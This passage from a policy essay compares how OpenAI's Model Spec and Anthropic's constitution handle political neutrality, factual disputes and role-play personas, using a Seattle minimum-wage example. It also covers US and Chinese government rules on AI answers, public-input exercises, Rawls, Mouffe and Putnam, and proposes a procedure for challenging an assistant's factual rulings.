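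The model may still use priorities the user has mentioned if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. For example, it may consider her preference for predictable hours when she compares job offers. It could also tell the café owner that a faster rise looks risky given her concern for small firms.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. This instruction is harder to apply because the two can conflict. For example, the rumour that Seattle has abolished its minimum wage could become widely accepted without evidence. The separate instruction on factual questions implies that models should follow the evidence in that case, but a question about raising the wage mixes facts with values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do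 in difficult cases. Some older examples have the same fault, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgement. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and let Claude weigh them, though it concedes that clear rules would make Claude's behaviour more predictable and easier to evaluate. It wants Claude to give balanced information on politics and not volunteer opinions on contested issues, as most professionals who serve the public do. It also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with an official scientific or government body.

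Anthropic also lets Claude answer within a framework when the framework is clear from context. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain its traditional meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The user can always ask Claude whether it does and get a direct answer.

Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which everyone else gives instructions. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

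### A persona that denies a settled fact

Suppose the café owner asks the assistant for a character named Ray, a radio host who insists that Seattle has abolished its minimum wage. The right response depends on who will hear Ray and what they might do next.

| Situation | Under OpenAI's rules | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| She wants lines for a comedy sketch | Play Ray without correcting him | Play Ray, since nobody will take his lines as Claude's own claims |
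| She asks what she really has to pay her staff | Give the true rate | Give the true rate, because her question steps outside the fiction |
| A business group puts Ray in an app, and the dishwasher asks what she is owed | Honesty is the default, but a developer can override some defaults | Refuse to deceive her, because businesses may not use Claude to give users harmful false information |

The app is the hardest case for OpenAI. Its 2025 text lets a developer build an assistant that argues against affirmative action, and the text acknowledges that users may not know the developer has done this. The rule against lying is also only a user-level default, so on a literal reading a developer could switch it off. OpenAI would then have to rely on other protections, including a ban on manipulation and usage policies against some forms of deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside developers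 are not allowed to introduce biases or omissions that undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion. Either company's rules would probably protect the dishwasher, but Anthropic's rule does so more directly.

The tarot example works because most people know they can ask about a card without believing in tarot. A café owner who believes the rumour and asks Ray to confirm it is mistaken about a fact, not asking within a framework, and an assistant that stays in character could cost somebody money. If she paid $15 an hour instead of $21.30, a full-time worker would lose $252 a week. A sensible rule is to drop the persona whenever a listener might act on the false claim. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle the general problem of false or unsupported premises.

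### Government rules on neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

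The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. It directs agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose its contract and be charged for shutting the system down. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

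The first condition is close to what both companies already promise. The second is less neutral than its name suggests, because the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently is partly an empirical question, which researchers test by sending out matched applications. A vendor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to make its model vague about the results of those tests.

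The requirement that users can see any built-in judgement is good. It would make an agency's assistant that argued against affirmative action show users its slant. This is stricter than OpenAI's rule for outside developers.

The order applies only to models the government buys, but companies tend to sell similar models to everyone, so its influence could be wider. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of it. Given the timing, the order may have influenced them, though both had other reasons to care about the subject.

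Officials can also mistake a value judgement for a factual error. In the same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four technology companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the ranking as false information, but any such ranking depends on which acts count and how much weight each gets, so it can't be false in the way a wrong wage rate is.

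China goes further and regulates what services may tell the public. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to subvert the state, while also telling providers to improve accuracy. A 2024 technical standard turned these rules into quotas by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system and history. So a provider can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions, and the answers the model gives must be acceptable to the state.

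An American vendor can turn down a federal contract and still sell its model to the public, but a Chinese provider has no such choice. In both countries, though, the people who judge whether a model is acceptable have a political stake in its answers.

Company rules offer limited protection against this. OpenAI's 2025 text cites the Tiananmen Square massacre as a subject that a model should discuss plainly. It forbids local versions of ChatGPT to override most of its principles, except to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. Two users in different countries could still get different facts, though they might be able to find out why.

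### Can laws on speech and broadcasting help?

Abiri and Towfigh describe two older ways that democracies protect a range of views. Speech rights let dissenters into public debate, and media regulation makes powerful outlets carry more than one side. The best-known American example of such regulation is the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on important public matters. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012) that formal access to channels isn't enough, and that programmes overall should reflect the variety of opinions in society.

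Abiri and Towfigh argue that neither approach works for generative AI. A right to speak doesn't help a group whose views are already in the training text but rarely appear in the answers. A broadcasting regulator can review an editor's decision to run a programme, but nobody at an AI company decides what each user will read. They conclude that the law should regulate how companies build models, including the training data and the methods companies use to align models with human values. Existing laws regulate training only for other purposes. For example, the EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk systems, but Abiri and Towfigh describe this requirement as a product-safety standard.

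They are right that a regulator can't review billions of private answers one by one, but it could require a company to publish an editorial policy and test the model against it. The Model Spec is already such a policy, with an identifiable publisher, so their claim that generative AI has no editorial gate goes too far. They also claim that alignment changes a model's statements but not its knowledge. That may be true, but the earlier survey comparisons showed that post-training can greatly change the views a model expresses.

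Regulating training would also raise the same problem again, because a public body that set the right mix of training text would be deciding which ways of knowing deserve to be included. The American and Chinese rules suggest how a government might use that power. Disclosure and testing requirements would give it less control over the content, but they would also do less for a language community that has hardly any text to train on.

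### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, gave roughly 1,000 Americans an unusually direct role in choosing principles for training a model. The participants resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis to propose 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept the ones with enough support across the two opinion groups that emerged, and reworded them as principles.

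About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, but the two reflected similar political views and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but didn't let the public decide the rest. The current constitution has a primary author at Anthropic, and the company also credits contributors inside and outside the firm, including several Claude models.

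OpenAI has also asked for comments, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a revision that drew on feedback about the first version. In 2025, OpenAI's Collective Alignment project had more than 1,000 people from many countries judge possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their judgements with the Spec, found broad agreement, and changed some passages where the two differed. OpenAI's release notes for September 2025 list improvements to the sections on truth-seeking and on the limits of acceptable content. But OpenAI declined to loosen its rules on political content tailored to particular people, because it feared large-scale targeting.

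That was probably a wise decision, and it also shows that the participants only advised OpenAI, which made the final decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) accurately describes this arrangement when it says more people should be able to "help shape" AI.

Panels of this size also give small minorities little protection. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members among 1,000 participants, too few to form a visible opinion group or to block a statement they all reject. And a vote can't establish a fact, so it makes more sense to ask the public how an assistant should handle disagreement about the minimum wage than to ask what the minimum wage is.

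### Reasonable disagreement or lasting conflict?

The American philosopher John Rawls offers the most obvious defence of sharing facts while letting values differ. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that free people who reason carefully will still end up with different religions and moral outlooks, which he called reasonable pluralism. They disagree because the evidence on hard questions is complex, people weigh it differently, and their experience affects how they judge it. He concluded that citizens who have to share basic laws should justify them with reasons that others could reasonably accept, and should rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions for facts.

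This fits the dishwasher and the café owner well. Each can accept that the other is reasonable, and both can start from $21.30. It also helps explain why a company might stay neutral on taxes but not on slavery. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to offer others fair terms and to live by them. Popularity doesn't make a view reasonable, so a proposal to take away some residents' vote would fail his test even if most of the city supported it.

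The phrase "not controversial" is hard to apply because a political party can make a scientific finding controversial just by attacking it. If an assistant then stopped treating the finding as settled, anyone with a large enough audience could change what it presents as fact. If it considered only controversy among competent researchers, someone would have to decide who is competent. Rawls also meant these limits mainly for public argument about a society's basic laws, and left people free to argue from their full religious or moral beliefs in churches, clubs and universities. His argument therefore doesn't justify a company imposing the same limits on private conversations.

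The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the hope that reasonable people will converge on common terms. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus excludes somebody, and that calling the excluded unreasonable disguises a political decision as a moral one. She thinks democracies can't remove conflict but can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy while accepting each other's right to defend their views.

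The exercise with Anthropic gives Mouffe some support. A statement that would put the common good ahead of individual rights failed to win enough agreement, and so did one that would do the opposite. The filter for agreement thus removed both sides of one of the oldest disputes in politics, and the model has to decide without any instruction from the public how to handle conversations where rights and the common good conflict. Mouffe's approach would keep both statements, label them as an ongoing dispute and let users see which one an answer rests on. Her account also predicts that people will fight over the meaning of neutrality, as they have over the American order.

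But Mouffe's theory doesn't help an assistant decide what to tell someone who asks for the current wage. If every line between fact and opinion is political, a powerful group might conclude that it can redraw any of them. Mouffe doesn't go that far, since she expects adversaries to share a commitment to liberty and equality, which also draws a line. Adversaries also need common facts to argue at all, as the $25 ballot measure showed.

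The two theories seem to suit different parts of the answer. Rawls gives a good reason to use the same evidence for everyone, while Mouffe gives one for acknowledging the conflict that remains and naming whoever decided which views to exclude.

### Facts with values inside them

Both positions assume that an assistant can tell facts from values. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that the two cannot always be separated. He pointed to words such as "cruel", which describe and judge at the same time. Nobody can remove the judgement and keep a neutral description that picks out the same acts.

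Similarly, to count poor people, a statistician has to decide what a person needs, which is partly a judgement about what makes a decent life. For 2024, the US Census Bureau published a poverty rate of 10.6% under its official measure and 12.9% under a supplemental one, which takes account of things like taxes, non-cash benefits and housing costs.

The choice of measure can even reverse an answer. Suppose a dishwasher's household income rises from $30,000 to $33,000 while the city's median rises from $60,000 to $72,000. If the poverty line is fixed at $32,000, the household has escaped poverty. If the line is half the median, it rises from $30,000 to $36,000, and the household has fallen into poverty. An assistant that says "poverty fell" has favored the fixed line, even if its developers didn't intend it to.

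This objection shows that an assistant can't sort every sentence into fact or value judgement, but not that sorting is useless. Putnam himself rejected a strict dichotomy but accepted that the distinction is useful for some purposes. The distinction can separate clear cases even if many others are unclear. The wage of $21.30 is clearly a fact, for example, and the claim that low-paid workers deserve more is clearly a value judgement.

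When a claim mixes fact and value, the assistant can name the measure it is using. Both sides can check whether "the household's income rose above a fixed line of $32,000" is true. Whether to use a fixed or a relative poverty line is a separate question about what people need and whether they should keep pace with their neighbours. When two measures move in opposite directions, the assistant should report both.

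This takes more words, and choosing which of the two figures to put first still involves some judgement. It also leaves out people who object to both measures. A worker might say that neither captures the strain of closing at night and opening the next morning, which may be a reason to collect new evidence.

### How to contest a ruling

Even clear factual rulings can be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, and labelled this a fact. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health bodies to recognise airborne spread. The organisation then accepted that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded and badly ventilated rooms, and by the end of 2021 its public advice described it.

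An assistant that treated official bodies as the only reliable sources would have told users in April 2020 that COVID-19 wasn't airborne. Anthropic's rule would have allowed a better answer, that the World Health Organization denied airborne spread but some aerosol specialists disagreed. However, a model that can depart from official advice can also do so wrongly. That spring, some doctors promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment, and large trials later found that it didn't help patients in hospital. Even a well-calibrated model therefore needs a way for people to challenge and correct its judgements.

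OpenAI already publishes a log of changes to the Spec. This lets outsiders follow the rules, but not the status of a particular claim. The vendors' reporting channel in the American guidance is closer to what is needed, although a channel for complaints doesn't guarantee that anyone independent will review them. A fuller procedure might work like this:

1. The company publishes each important ruling with its exact wording, status, sources and date. "Not airborne" should have been more precise, because scientists disagreed partly about what the word covered.
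2. Anyone can challenge the ruling, in any language, by offering evidence or pointing out an error in the reasoning. Ten thousand copies of one complaint count as one challenge, so that a campaign can't win by volume.
3. People who didn't make the original ruling review the challenge. They declare their interests and come from every relevant field. For the virus, this would have meant including physicists and engineers who study aerosols as well as doctors.
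4. If the challenge is serious, the assistant marks the claim as under review while the reviewers work. They set the deadline by the harm that a mistake could do, which in a pandemic might mean days.
5. The reviewers publish their decision, their reasons, any dissent and the kind of evidence that would reopen the case.
6. The company corrects the claim for every persona, language and user profile at once. Where it can, it also tells people who relied on the old answer.

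Step 4 is open to abuse. A group that wanted to spread doubt about vaccines could keep claims about them under review by filing one challenge after another. The reviewers would therefore have to screen challenges quickly and reject any that repeat old evidence. Screening also gives the reviewers power, and in April 2020 they might have used it to dismiss the aerosol scientists as a fringe group. Publishing their reasons would let other scientists see and answer that mistake, though it wouldn't prevent it.

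The procedure also needs somebody who can overrule the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a partial model. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. An AI company could similarly let an outside panel decide whether a claim is settled, contested or under review, while keeping control of its assistant's tone and defaults. If the company alone appointed and paid the panel, people would have good reason to doubt the panel's independence. Several companies could instead share the cost, and universities and community groups could choose some of the members. A union's assistant and a café owners' assistant could then both use the panel's rulings.
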